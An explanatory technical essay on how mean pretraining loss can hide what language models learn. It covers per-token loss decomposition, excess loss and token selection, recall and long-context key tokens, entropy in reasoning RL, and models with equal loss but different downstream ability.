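Even the loss on a single token can hide what a model has learned. If predicting a token depends on two skills, and the model gets better at one while getting worse at the other, the two changes can cancel and leave the token's loss flat. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026) presents a method called POLCA for separating such changes.

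Training moves a model's parameters through a space with millions of dimensions. POLCA breaks that movement into a small number of directions and works out how much each direction changed the loss on each token:

1. At regular points in training, find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions already found.
2. Between one saved version of the model and the next, measure how far the parameters moved along each direction.
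3. For each token, multiply that distance by the slope of the token's loss in the same direction, and add a correction for curvature.
4. Add up these changes over training, which gives every token a separate loss curve for each direction.
5. For each direction, group the tokens whose curves change at similar times.

Tokens in the same group probably depend on the same skill. Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a 9-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. In 907 + 526 = 1433, the model has to carry a 1 into the tens place and another into the thousands place. Carrying is a separate skill, but it does not produce a distinctive loss curve.

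Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated them by digit position but not by whether they involved a carry. Even in the group with the largest share of carries, only 51% of tokens involved one. In the best POLCA group, 97% did, and that group contained about three quarters of the relevant carries, excluding tokens that the grouping method had rejected as outliers.

The researchers then looked for breakthroughs after step 1,000, when the mean loss had levelled off. They defined a curve's breakthrough as the point where its slope changed most abruptly. By this measure, 35.5% of POLCA groups had a late breakthrough, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves.

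Random directions still produced a group with 90% carries, but only 3% of their groups had a late breakthrough. POLCA selects directions where the loss curves sharply, which may make it more likely to find abrupt changes. The 35.5% therefore applies to this method and task, and other models may have a very different proportion of hidden breakthroughs.

They also applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The groups they could label involved patterns such as a comma after a parenthetical phrase, or "from" and "the" after the first clause of a sentence. Two groups moved in opposite directions. One contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital", and the other contained similar phrases that do not, such as items in a list. The labels were based on parts of speech, so they would not have covered most skills that grammar can't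 describe.

POLCA shows that a model can change abruptly while its mean loss barely moves. Such a change doesn't necessarily improve the model's predictions, because loss can fall along one direction while rising along another. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the method needs many saved versions of a model and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute. Nobody can yet use these experiments to say how many useful abilities a large model gains while its loss looks flat.

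### Noise, or something still to learn

A high loss on a token doesn't show whether a better model could have predicted it. A loss of 5 nats could come from a randomly chosen locker number or from the answer to a sum that the model can't do. An ideal predictor would still have a high loss on the locker number, but almost none on the answer. To separate the unavoidable part of the loss from the reducible part, researchers would need to know the token's true probability given the preceding text. They can't estimate this by counting how often each continuation follows a long passage, because the passage usually occurs only once.

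Tracking the loss during training helps only partly. In *RHO-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) continued training Tinyllama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. After every billion training tokens, they measured the loss on about 320,000 validation tokens. They then fitted a straight line to each token's losses and sorted the tokens by how far the line rose or fell.

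| Class | Change along the fitted line | Final loss | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Down by more than 0.2 | Any | 26% |
| Rising | Up by more than 0.2 | Any | 12% |
| Staying low | At most 0.2 either way | At or below the average | 51% |
| Staying high | At most 0.2 either way | Above the average | 11% |

Assuming the usual natural logarithms, a fall of 0.2 in a token's loss means the probability of the right token rose by about 22%. Only a quarter of tokens improved by at least that much, and nearly half as many got worse by the same margin. These shares are for a model that had already trained on a large amount of text, so they would be different for a model starting from scratch.

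Lin and colleagues suggest that the 11% of tokens whose loss stayed high are probably unpredictable. Many of the tokens whose losses kept fluctuating did come from messy text, including gibberish, timetables and lists of references. But a token's loss can also stay high because the model isn't yet able to learn it.

The arithmetic experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how similar learnable problems and noise can look in the loss. Every expression had exactly one correct answer, so all of the loss was avoidable. The researchers took expressions that the model had not learned by the end of an earlier run and replaced their answers with random wrong ones. When these made up 5% of the training examples, the validation loss over the next 10,000 steps was almost the same as with the correct answers.

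### What a reference model can reveal

Comparing a model with a second, reference model can show that some of its loss is avoidable. A token's excess loss is the first model's loss minus the reference model's loss. If these are 3.0 and 0.5 nats, the excess is 2.5 nats. If both are 5 nats, the excess is zero, and the token might be random or too hard for both models.

The comparison is most reliable as an average over many tokens. If p is the true distribution, q the first model and r the reference, then

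average excess loss = KL(p‖q) − KL(p‖r)

The unknown entropy cancels, and neither KL term can be negative, so the average excess loss is at most the first model's reducible loss. Apart from sampling error, it is therefore a lower bound on how much that model could still improve. A stronger reference model raises this bound, but even with a very strong one, some of the remaining loss may be reducible rather than noise.

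Excess loss on a single token can be a misleading measure of what a model has left to learn. Suppose the first model correctly gives a fair coin a probability of 0.5 for heads, while the reference model gives 0.8. The first model then has an excess loss of 0.47 nats whenever the coin comes up heads, although it has nothing left to learn about the coin. On tails the excess is −0.92 nats, so the average is −0.22. Researchers who keep only the tokens with high excess loss would keep the heads and discard the tails, and so overestimate the reducible loss. To avoid this, they need to choose tokens without looking at the excess, for example by taking every token in a set of new documents. The documents must also be new to the reference model, because it could have memorised unpredictable details, such as a random locker number, from documents it was trained on.

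Lin and colleagues used excess loss to decide which tokens a model should train on. They trained the reference model on 0.5 billion tokens of carefully chosen mathematical text, some of it written by GPT models. The model being trained still processed every token, but it learned only from the 60% or 70% in each batch with the highest excess loss.

Training on selected tokens greatly improved mathematical ability. Tinyllama averaged 38.1% across nine tests, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same web pages. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it scored 29.8% with selection and 6.4% without. The larger Mistral-7B averaged 66.2% with selection and 55.8% without. In a separate experiment with 80 billion tokens of general text and code, selection raised Tinyllama's average over 15 benchmarks by 6.8 points.

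Removing noise explains only part of this. The reference model started from the same base model as the model in training, so its main advantage was the carefully chosen text it had been trained on. The tokens with high excess loss were the ones this text had made easier to predict, and many of them concerned mathematics.

Lin and colleagues also tried a reference model trained only on the ordinary web pages. They selected tokens that it predicted well in contexts where it was fairly certain. Tinyllama's average on six of the tests rose from 21.5% to 24.8%, a gain of 3.3 points. Selection with the carefully chosen text had raised the same average by about 22.6 points. Most of that larger gain therefore came from the additional text, although filtering alone may have helped a little.

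When Lin and colleagues trained models on selected tokens, the loss on unselected tokens rose substantially while mathematics scores improved. The average loss over all tokens would therefore understate the improvement. They tested no models above 7 billion parameters, so the effect may be weaker in larger ones.

### What repeated runs can reveal

Repeating a training run with a different random seed addresses the other source of doubt, chance differences between models. If a token's loss drops at a similar point in several runs, the model has probably learned something systematic, whereas a drop that does not recur may be an accident of one run. Michaud and colleagues recommended this check for their sharp drops, and Wang and colleagues' three runs provide it for a small number of examples.

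The order in which models learn examples also seems fairly stable. Wang and colleagues trained two models on arithmetic expressions, one with equal numbers of each length and the other with mostly short ones. For the 5,955 test expressions that both models learned during the measured part of training, the correlation between the two learning orders was 0.87, though the order was less consistent for expressions learned late. Estimates of what a model will learn next are therefore least precise for tokens learned late, which matter most when comparing well-trained models.

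Repeating training runs can't reveal the true probability of a token. An arbitrary locker number will have a high loss in every run, and so will a sum that is too hard for all the models. If a later model reliably predicts such sums in new text, their loss was reducible. No number of failed runs can prove that a token's loss is irreducible, so any estimate of how much of the remaining loss is noise may be too high.

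## Which tokens separate weaker models from stronger ones

Researchers have sorted tokens by what a model seems to need in order to predict them, such as a memorised fact or a look back at an earlier page, and compared models on each group. By the dilution formula, a group with a share f of all tokens and an average difference of g nats contributes f · g to the difference in mean loss, ΔL. Its share of the gap is therefore

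f · g / ΔL

If a group makes up 5% of the tokens and two models' mean losses on it differ by 0.4 nats, it contributes 0.02 nats to the gap in their overall mean loss. That is 40% of a 0.05-nat gap, but only 4% of a 0.5-nat gap. The groups below overlap, because a rare name can also be a repeated one, so their shares don't add up to 100%.

### Facts and rare names

Some tokens are predictable only to a model that has memorised a fact, such as the surname of a minister or the year of a treaty. These tokens are hard to label in ordinary text, but obscure facts often involve rare words, which are easy to find by counting how often each word occurs.

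*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) collected test text from 546 domains, including subreddits, academic fields and programming languages, and measured loss by vocabulary type as well as by token. A type is an entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary, and a token is one occurrence of it, so "the cat saw the dog" contains two tokens of the type "the". Rare types had a higher average loss than common ones. But on text from 100 large websites, 5% of the types accounted for about half of the total loss of the model Pythia-7B.

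Common words contribute this much because they occur so often and are not always easy to predict. After "she opened the", the next word could be "door", "letter", "window" or another common word. A token's frequency is also a poor guide to whether predicting it requires factual knowledge. The digits in a treaty's date are common tokens, but predicting them requires knowing the date. The last piece of a long chemical name may be a rare token that any model can predict from the pieces before it.

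Magnusson and colleagues also compared Pythia-7B with the smaller Pythia-1B. The larger model had lower perplexity in every domain, but the smaller one had lower average loss on 8.5% of types in the website text and on 32.1% in a collection of tweets. Most of these types were rare, and losses on rare types are noisy because they are averaged over few occurrences. However, the smaller model was also better on about 10% of common types, where noise is a less likely explanation. One was the pronoun "I", which occurred 14,703 times in a corpus of English from around the world.

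These percentages count every type equally, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from rare words. The larger model was almost always better on common types, which account for much of the loss, so a good part of the gap probably comes from them. Rare words are among the last that models learn, but they aren't necessarily the main difference between two models.

Some differences in loss have little to do with knowledge or reasoning. Magnusson and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. Its perplexity was 14 on one set of academic papers and 391,171 on another. Guessing evenly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have given a perplexity of about 50,000. The second set contained a lot of LaTeX, the markup that scientists use for equations, which C4's filters had probably removed from the training text. The model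 may know the subject of the papers reasonably well, but a few domains like this can dominate an average over many.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, thinks current models are so large because they memorise knowledge. He compares pretraining to a closed-book exam that requires reciting arbitrary passages of the internet given only the first few words. Models do this very well, and can recite the cryptographic hashes of common numbers. The internet also contains demonstrations of thinking, but in Karpathy's view these are "entangled" with knowledge, so a model trained on ordinary text has to absorb both.

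He expects large models to help rewrite the training text into a better form for smaller models to learn from. He wants to produce what he calls a cognitive core, a model with a few billion parameters that has less encyclopaedic knowledge in order to have more ability. He guesses that even GPT-2 would seem clever by current standards if it had perfect training text, though its MMLU score might be a little lower because it wouldn't remember all of its chemistry. He also thinks that memory can hinder a model. When he wrote an unconventional code repository, the models he used kept mistaking it for the ordinary code in their training data.

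If Karpathy is right, a cognitive core would have a higher loss on ordinary web text than a much larger model because it would know fewer facts, but it might solve problems just as well, so mean loss would understate its ability. His view is a forecast about training, though, and he doesn't measure how much loss comes from facts. It also assumes that thinking and knowledge can be separated, which is more plausible for logic puzzles than for medical diagnosis. Sparse expert models, which add parameters without adding much computation per token, provide a partial test.

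### Recall from the context

A model is unlikely to guess an unfamiliar surname the first time it appears in a text, but it can copy the name when it appears again. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues tested how well different architectures do this copying in *Zoology* (2023).

Most language models use attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones and lets the model pick out the relevant ones wherever they are. This takes a lot of computation for long texts. Gated convolutions need less. They combine earlier tokens using filters that are fixed after training, so a token's weight depends on how far back it is, and then multiply the result by a transformed copy of the input. Arora and colleagues trained 17 models, some of each kind, on the Pile, a large mixture of text sources. The models had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and most were trained on 10 billion tokens.

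To find tokens that require recall, one study looked for pairs of neighbouring tokens that had appeared earlier in the same text. It counted the second token of a repeated pair as a recall token if the pair had occurred at most 1,250 times in the training data. The limit excludes pairs such as "of the", which a model can predict without looking back. Recall tokens made up 6.4% of the tokens in the Pile.

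The table gives the losses, in nats per token, of the models with roughly 125 to 170 million parameters. Hyena, RWKV and H3 are gated convolutions, and the model in the last row has no gating.

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens | Share of the gap to attention from recall tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 2.40 | 0.77 | 2.52 | – |
| Hyena | 2.45 | 1.61 | 2.51 | 100% |
| RWKV | 2.45 | 1.74 | 2.51 | 100% |
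| H3 | 2.49 | 1.91 | 2.53 | 88% |
| Plain convolution | 2.83 | 3.24 | 2.80 | 40% |

Hyena's mean loss is only 0.05 nats higher than the attention model's, close to the estimated gap between Chinchilla and Gopher. On recall tokens, however, its loss is 0.84 nats higher. These tokens make up 6.4% of the total, so they add 0.054 nats to the mean loss, which accounts for the whole gap. On all other tokens, Hyena does as well as the attention model.

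Arora and colleagues attribute an average of 82% of the gap to recall, but the share varied widely between architectures. Their figure of 98% for Hyena with about 360 million parameters is doubtful, because the perplexities they print for that model imply about 65%.

More parameters didn't make up for Hyena's weakness at recall. An attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 on recall tokens, while a Hyena model 20 times its size, trained on 50 billion tokens, had 3.43.

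This was surprising because gated convolutions had passed earlier tests of recall perfectly. Those tests used a small vocabulary and required the model to recall one item at a fixed position. Arora and colleagues designed a harder synthetic task, multi-query associative recall. For example, a model is given "A 4 B 3 C 6", followed by B and A again, and has to produce 3 and 4. The items come from a large vocabulary and can be repeated at any distance from their first appearance. Attention can solve this task with internal vectors of the same size for any length of text, whereas the gated convolutions they analysed needed larger vectors for longer texts.

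They then tested whether recall caused the gap by adding attention to a convolutional model, only at positions where a pair of tokens repeated and in fewer than 10% of its layers. The modified model outperformed the ordinary attention model on the Pile, which is stronger evidence of this than the correlation between recall errors and mean loss. The method for finding recall tokens is rough, because it misses information repeated in different words and includes some pairs that repeat by coincidence.

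The result also depends on which models are compared. When the attention model grew from 125 to 360 million parameters, its loss fell from 0.77 to 0.69 on recall tokens and from 2.52 to 2.36 on the others. Recall tokens therefore contributed less than 4% of the improvement, which is below their share of the text. Recall separates attention from gated convolutions, but it explains little of the difference between a small attention model and a larger one. These models were small, so the share may differ for larger ones.

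### Long-range dependence

Some tokens depend on recalling something recent, such as a name from the previous sentence. Others depend on something thousands of tokens back, and these can affect mean loss even less. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that perplexity on short texts predicts performance on short tasks well, but the link is much weaker for long texts.

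*What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem with perplexity to averaging over all tokens. In one retrieval test, the model reads many numbered lines and has to report the value on one of them. Most of the answer is a standard phrase that a model can complete without reading the lines. Perplexity on the value closely tracked accuracy, while perplexity on the rest of the answer was nearly unrelated to it.

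Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues had a strong reference model predict every token twice, once with the full context and once with only the last few thousand tokens. They called a token a key token if it met two conditions:

log P(token | full context) − log P(token | short context) > 2

log P(token | full context) > −2

The first condition means that the distant text multiplies the token's probability by at least 7.4. The second means that the token's probability with the full context is above 13.5%, which excludes tokens that remain hard even then. If the name of a government agency has a probability of 2% with the short context and 60% with the full one, it is a key token. On the retrieval test, the two conditions together separated answer tokens from the rest with 98.2% accuracy.

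Fang and colleagues then calculated perplexity on long US government reports, both over all tokens and over key tokens only. The table shows how each measure correlated with models' scores on three tests of long-context ability. Lower perplexity is better, so a perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1.

| Tokens included | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
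| Key tokens | −0.96 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The key tokens came from one reference model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, but using the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B as the reference gave nearly the same correlations. Using each model to identify its own key tokens did not work, because a model that can't use distant text can't identify the tokens that depend on it.

Differences between the models' tokenizers may partly explain the weak correlation for all tokens. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, avoided this problem by training 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with the same tokenizer and data, varying only details of the architecture. The models' scores on HELMET, another long-context test, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Loss at the end of pretraining explained 29% of the variation in these scores, and loss after further training on long texts explained 6%. But perplexity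 on key tokens correlated closely with the scores.

Key tokens are rare. Fewer than 10% of the tokens in the government reports met Fang and colleagues' first condition. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) applied both conditions to 50 of these reports, each cut to at most 32,768 tokens, and found 3,920 key tokens, or about 78 per report. Even if key tokens made up 1% of a text, lowering the loss on each of them by 1 nat would lower the mean loss by only 0.01 nats. Having so few key tokens also makes the measure noisy. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) leaves out documents with fewer than ten key tokens because their perplexities can be extreme.

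None of these results shows how much of the gap in mean loss comes from key tokens, and the share may be small. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context lowered the loss on more than 40% of tokens in almost all settings. The benefit is therefore spread over many tokens, most of which probably improve too little to count as key tokens. Loss on key tokens may predict long-context scores well because those tokens resemble the test questions, even if most of the gain in mean loss comes from other tokens.

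Training experiments support the view that key tokens matter for ability. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on books and gave each token up to five times the usual weight, depending on how much the distant text raised its probability. After 200 steps, accuracy on LongEval was 46%, compared with 24% for ordinary training. The gain on LongBench was only 1.3 points, and the gain on LongEval was only 2 points when the training text was scientific papers. *Revisiting Long-context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective* (2025) later applied the same weighting to Llama3-8B and raised its score on a version of LongBench from 25.5 to 32.9. A competing training method reached 29.1 with the same data.

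Key tokens chosen for long-context ability don't measure ability in general. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used them on short chains of reasoning. In its comparison of reasoning styles, perplexity based on key tokens had a rank correlation of only about 0.6, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

#### How much context a model can use

Loss on key tokens falls smoothly with more training. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula like the 2022 scaling law to 109 training configurations, with separate terms for model size, short-text training and long-text training. When fitted to smaller models, the formula predicted the loss of a model more than three times as large to within 2% on average. But its constant term, which should represent the lowest possible loss, came out negative.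 Loss can't be negative, so the formula can't be used to estimate how far this loss could fall.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer an explanation of why longer contexts become usable with more data:

1. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−β.
2. In a training set of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent links with a strength of about P^−1/2.
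3. A model can learn a link only if it is stronger than this noise, so the longest distance it can use grows as P^(1/(2β)).
4. The entropy of the next token, given the n tokens before it, approaches its limit as n^−γ.

If the model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, most of its reducible loss comes from context beyond that reach, and the reducible loss falls with the amount of data, P, as P^(−γ/(2β)). If β were 1, a model would need four times as much data to double the length of context it can use. Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ at 0.325 for a collection of simple children's stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. By their formula, doubling the usable context removes about 20% of the reducible loss on the stories and 17% on the articles.

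The predicted rates closely matched the loss curves of models trained on both collections. This fits the earlier finding that models learn tokens later when those tokens require more context. But the models and collections were small, and the theory assumes that only the amount of data limits the model. It also measures context by how well it predicts the next token, so it doesn't show whether distant text helps by supplying a name, a topic or a premise in an argument.

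### Decision points in reasoning

When a model works through a mathematics problem, most of its tokens finish a word or continue a calculation already set up, but a few determine what it tries next. Researchers look for these few by measuring the entropy of the model's prediction q, −Σ q(y) log q(y), which is high when the model spreads its probability over several tokens.

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B write more than a million tokens of reasoning about problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. About half the tokens had entropy below 0.01 nats, meaning the model was almost certain of them. The top 20% had entropy above 0.672 nats, about that of a fair coin flip. Typical high-entropy words were "however", "because" and "suppose", which connect steps or introduce assumptions. Low-entropy tokens were often word endings or parts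 of formulas.

They then trained models with reinforcement learning, which makes choices that led to correct answers more likely. When only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy affected the training, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as with all tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model did better, by 7.7 points on the 2024 AIME and 11.0 points on the 2025 AIME. Training on only the other 80% of tokens made performance much worse.

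In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared token choices in four pairs of models, each a base model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. The trained version preferred a different token at only 1% to 4% of positions in the base model's solutions. Its preferred token was almost always among the base model's five most likely options, with exceptions at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions. The base model's entropy was about 8 to 13 times as high at the changed positions as elsewhere.

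In another experiment, the base model wrote a solution, and its token was replaced with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed. Accuracy rose to exactly that of the trained model. This follows almost entirely from the design, because both models always chose their most likely token, so replacing the base model's token at every disagreement produces the trained model's solution.

A second, more informative test replaced the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices only where the two disagreed and the base model's entropy was above 1.2 nats. This recovered all of the gain from reinforcement learning for one version of Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of it for another, and a substantial part for the remaining two pairs. Replacing tokens at random gave no improvement.

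Akgül and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly selects among solutions the base model already contains. As evidence, they trained base models only at high-entropy positions, using a few hundred of the models' own attempts at tens of problems. The results matched or exceeded full reinforcement learning at roughly a thousandth of the cost, though all the tests were in mathematics. A token's place among the base model's five most likely is weak evidence that the model could have completed the solution, since the top five at a point where solutions diverge will include most sensible ways to continue.

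#### Why entropy is not reducible loss

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is, not whether its probabilities are right. A model that gives a fair coin even odds has high entropy and no reducible loss, while certainty about a wrong digit produces a very high loss with almost no entropy. Entropy therefore can't establish that a fifth of tokens, or 1% to 4% of them, carry the reducible loss that matters for reasoning.

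The choice of text matters even more. Wang, Yu and colleagues measured entropy on text that the model had sampled from its own probabilities. Those probabilities are the true ones for such text, so the reducible loss is zero at every token, including the most uncertain. The reducible loss discussed so far is for text that people wrote, where the model's probabilities can be wrong. Disagreement between a base model and its trained version also doesn't show which one predicts human text better.

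These experiments show that a few token choices can cause a large difference in accuracy, particularly in a long solution, where one mistake can ruin the rest. Much of a difference in reasoning could therefore fail to show up in pretraining loss. The experiments did not test whether this happens with any particular pair of base models.

### Is the remaining gap mostly knowledge or reasoning?

Knowledge probably accounts for more of the remaining loss gap between strong models, measured in nats, than reasoning does, though the evidence is indirect. The internet contains a huge number of facts, each needed only occasionally, and models learn rare tokens late. Chinchilla did much better than Gopher on factual questions but slightly worse in formal logic. If Akgül and colleagues are right, base models already contain much of the reasoning that reinforcement learning brings out, and their weakness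 is often that they don't reliably prefer the right step.

Some evidence also counts against this. Models learn code and explicit reasoning late too, so models that have trained for longer should differ on them. Cagnetta and colleagues attribute most of the reducible loss to context that models can't yet use, which could be either kind of clue. The improvement from Pythia-1B to Pythia-7B included common words almost everywhere, and predicting a common word can depend on a fact, an inference or a sense of style.

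Even if knowledge makes up most of the gap in loss between two models, reasoning could still account for most of the difference in what they can do. Similarly, Hyena's poor recall barely raised its mean loss.

We still lack a breakdown, by what each token requires, of the loss gap between two strong base models on new human-written text. The models would need the same training data and tokenizer to avoid false differences from formatting and token boundaries. Researchers could then change the context, as Fang and colleagues did by shortening it. Suppose the stronger model better predicts the result of a calculation in a chemistry paper. If the gap disappears when both models see the relevant constants just before the calculation, the weaker model lacked knowledge. If the gap remains until they also see the intermediate steps, the weaker model lacked reasoning. Repeating this for a random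 sample of tokens would give f and g for each category, and comparing the results with test scores would show how much ability each nat corresponds to.

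## Models with equal loss and unequal ability

The Hyena model had almost the same mean loss as an attention model but was far worse at recalling names from earlier in a text. Researchers have found other pairs of models with similar loss but different ability by training models in different ways and by compressing them after training.

Two models with equal loss may score differently on a test for several reasons. One may be more capable, in which case it will score higher even before further training. It may only be easier to fine-tune, in which case its advantage will appear after fine-tuning. Or the models may have the same average loss but different losses on the kind of text the test uses. Measuring loss separately on that text would reveal this.

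### The same predictions from different representations

When researchers generate artificial text, they know the true probabilities and can tell when a model has almost no reducible loss left. For *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated text from a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (which moves between hidden states and emits a word from each), and an existing language model, OPT. The models they trained predicted a missing word from the words on both sides instead of predicting the next token, but the loss works the same way.

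To measure what a model had learned, the researchers froze its weights and trained a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the vectors the model computed for each token. On the grammar text, the probe had to identify the grammatical symbol at a given position in the sentence's structure.

At the same loss, larger models scored higher than smaller ones, by 6.9 points on the grammar text, 4.5 on the hidden Markov text and 2.0 on the OPT text. Scores also kept rising when training continued after the loss levelled off. In another comparison, the researchers kept the size at 235 million parameters and added a training objective designed to worsen the probe's results without raising the loss.

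| Model, grammar text | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil the probe | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

On task B, the spoiled model scored below a normally trained model with only 9 million parameters. The change in training therefore lowered the score by more than a 26-fold increase in size had raised it.

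In the last row, the probe received the true probabilities instead of input from a trained model. Those probabilities have no reducible loss, yet the probe scored worst on them. The probe's score therefore depends on how conveniently information is arranged inside a model, which the loss does not measure.

The two trained models are only 0.008 and 0.010 nats above the floor, so their predictions must be almost the same, and someone who used them only to fill in words would hardly notice a difference. The pretraining and test texts came from the same source, so a mismatch between them can't explain the result. The models differ in how easily a classifier can use what each has learned.

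Models of real text are further from the floor, which leaves more room for differences in ability. Models at the floor all make the same predictions, but two models that are both 0.2 nats above it can make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models learned better from examples in a prompt than smaller models with similar perplexity. Prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, so ease of fine-tuning can't explain that advantage.

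### Why a flat minimum might help

Liu and colleagues explain their results by the shape of the loss around the trained parameters. A minimum is sharp if small changes to the parameters raise the loss steeply, and flat if they hardly raise it. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes how the loss curves, and its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) measures the average curvature over all directions.

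Each training step uses a small random sample of text. Even at a minimum of the loss, the model cannot predict the text perfectly, so the steps keep shifting its parameters. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, these shifts gradually move a model towards flatter minima with the same loss. This would explain why more training helped after the loss had stopped falling.

Flatness would also explain why larger models do better at equal loss. A large network can imitate any smaller one by duplicating the smaller network's parameters, so its flattest minimum should be at least as flat. As the models trained on the grammar text grew, the trace, which is lower for flatter minima, fell from 19.8 to 12.6. The spoiled model had a trace of 19.3, compared with 8.0 for the normal one, and scored 5.5 points lower on a third task.

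These are correlations, but Liu and colleagues proved the connection for a very simple language. Each string in the language has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the model must fill in a missing one. It can do this by counting both kinds, which takes two artificial neurons, or by combining many random features whose errors cancel. Both methods give perfect predictions, but the counting solution is flatter and also works on a new task, measuring the imbalance in strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The proof covers a one-layer network, which is much simpler than any real language model.

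### A higher loss and a better fine-tuned model

Weight decay is a training setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) compared versions of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 210 billion tokens with a different weight decay. The table shows each version's pretraining loss and its average accuracy, before fine-tuning, on five tests of language and common sense.

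| Weight decay | Pretraining loss | Accuracy before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the usual value) | 2.6088 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56% |

The researchers then fine-tuned each version on six sets of questions with worked reasoning, in mathematics, medicine and other subjects. After fine-tuning, the two versions with higher losses did noticeably better than the version with the lowest loss, and a weight decay of 0.3 gave the best results.

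The 2022 scaling law, with its printed constants, roughly converts these differences in loss into differences in training data. Training this model on about 14% less data would raise its loss by 0.012 nats, the increase from the first row to the second. The increase of 0.098 nats to the third row corresponds to training on only a third of the data. Fine-tuning more than made up for both increases in loss.

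Before fine-tuning, however, accuracy followed the loss. The versions with more weight decay were no more capable as base models, and the one with the highest loss was clearly worse. Their advantage came from learning more during fine-tuning. Scores on the reasoning tasks before fine-tuning would test this more directly, since the accuracies in the table come from other tests.

The comparison is slightly flawed because the version with the usual weight decay came from an earlier project, while Han and colleagues trained the others themselves. But they found similar results in models trained for less time. When OLMo was trained on 30 billion tokens, loss was lowest at a weight decay of 0.6, but fine-tuned results were best at 1.0. They also tried many learning rates, batch sizes and other settings when fine-tuning the models trained for less time, and more weight decay in pretraining remained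 better.

They suggest that weight decay may help by making information in the model easier to separate with a linear probe, but they say their evidence is only correlational. Across the whole study, lower loss still tended to go with better fine-tuned scores. They also warn that for much larger models, or much longer training, a markedly lower loss may matter more than ease of fine-tuning.

### More training and a worse fine-tuned model

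Longer pretraining can also lower the loss while making fine-tuning less successful. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested versions of the open model OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. Between 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens, the base model improved on every test they used. But after they fine-tuned each version to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions.

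After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens performed about as well as a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion, so fine-tuning erased the benefit of half the training data. The published scaling law predicts that loss falls by only 0.03 nats between 1.5 and 3 trillion tokens, and by 0.01 nats between 2.3 and 3 trillion.

The saved versions came from a single training run in which the learning rate, the size of each training step, changed over time, so they differed in more than the amount of data. To avoid this, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters separately for each amount of data, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. With fixed fine-tuning settings, the models trained longest again lost the most of what they had learned in pretraining. Adding random noise to the parameters had the same effect, so the damage doesn't depend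 on the content of the fine-tuning data.

Their mathematical account uses a simple linear network that learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the network's squared error by σ². But it also gives the noise something new to damage, which adds 2dγ²σ to the error, where d is the number of dimensions and γ² is the variance of the noise. The net change in the error after noise is therefore

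(2dγ² − σ) · σ

Suppose 2dγ² is 0.1. Learning a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the error after noise by 0.2, but learning one of strength 0.05 raises it by 0.0025, even though it improves the network without noise. The remaining features are all weak, and each one makes the network worse once noise is added.

A smaller learning rate during fine-tuning reduces the damage, but the model may then learn less of the new task. Springer and colleagues did not see the problem in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B was trained on roughly 3,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 recommended in the 2022 scaling-law paper. Larger models may become fragile only after much longer training, or not at all.

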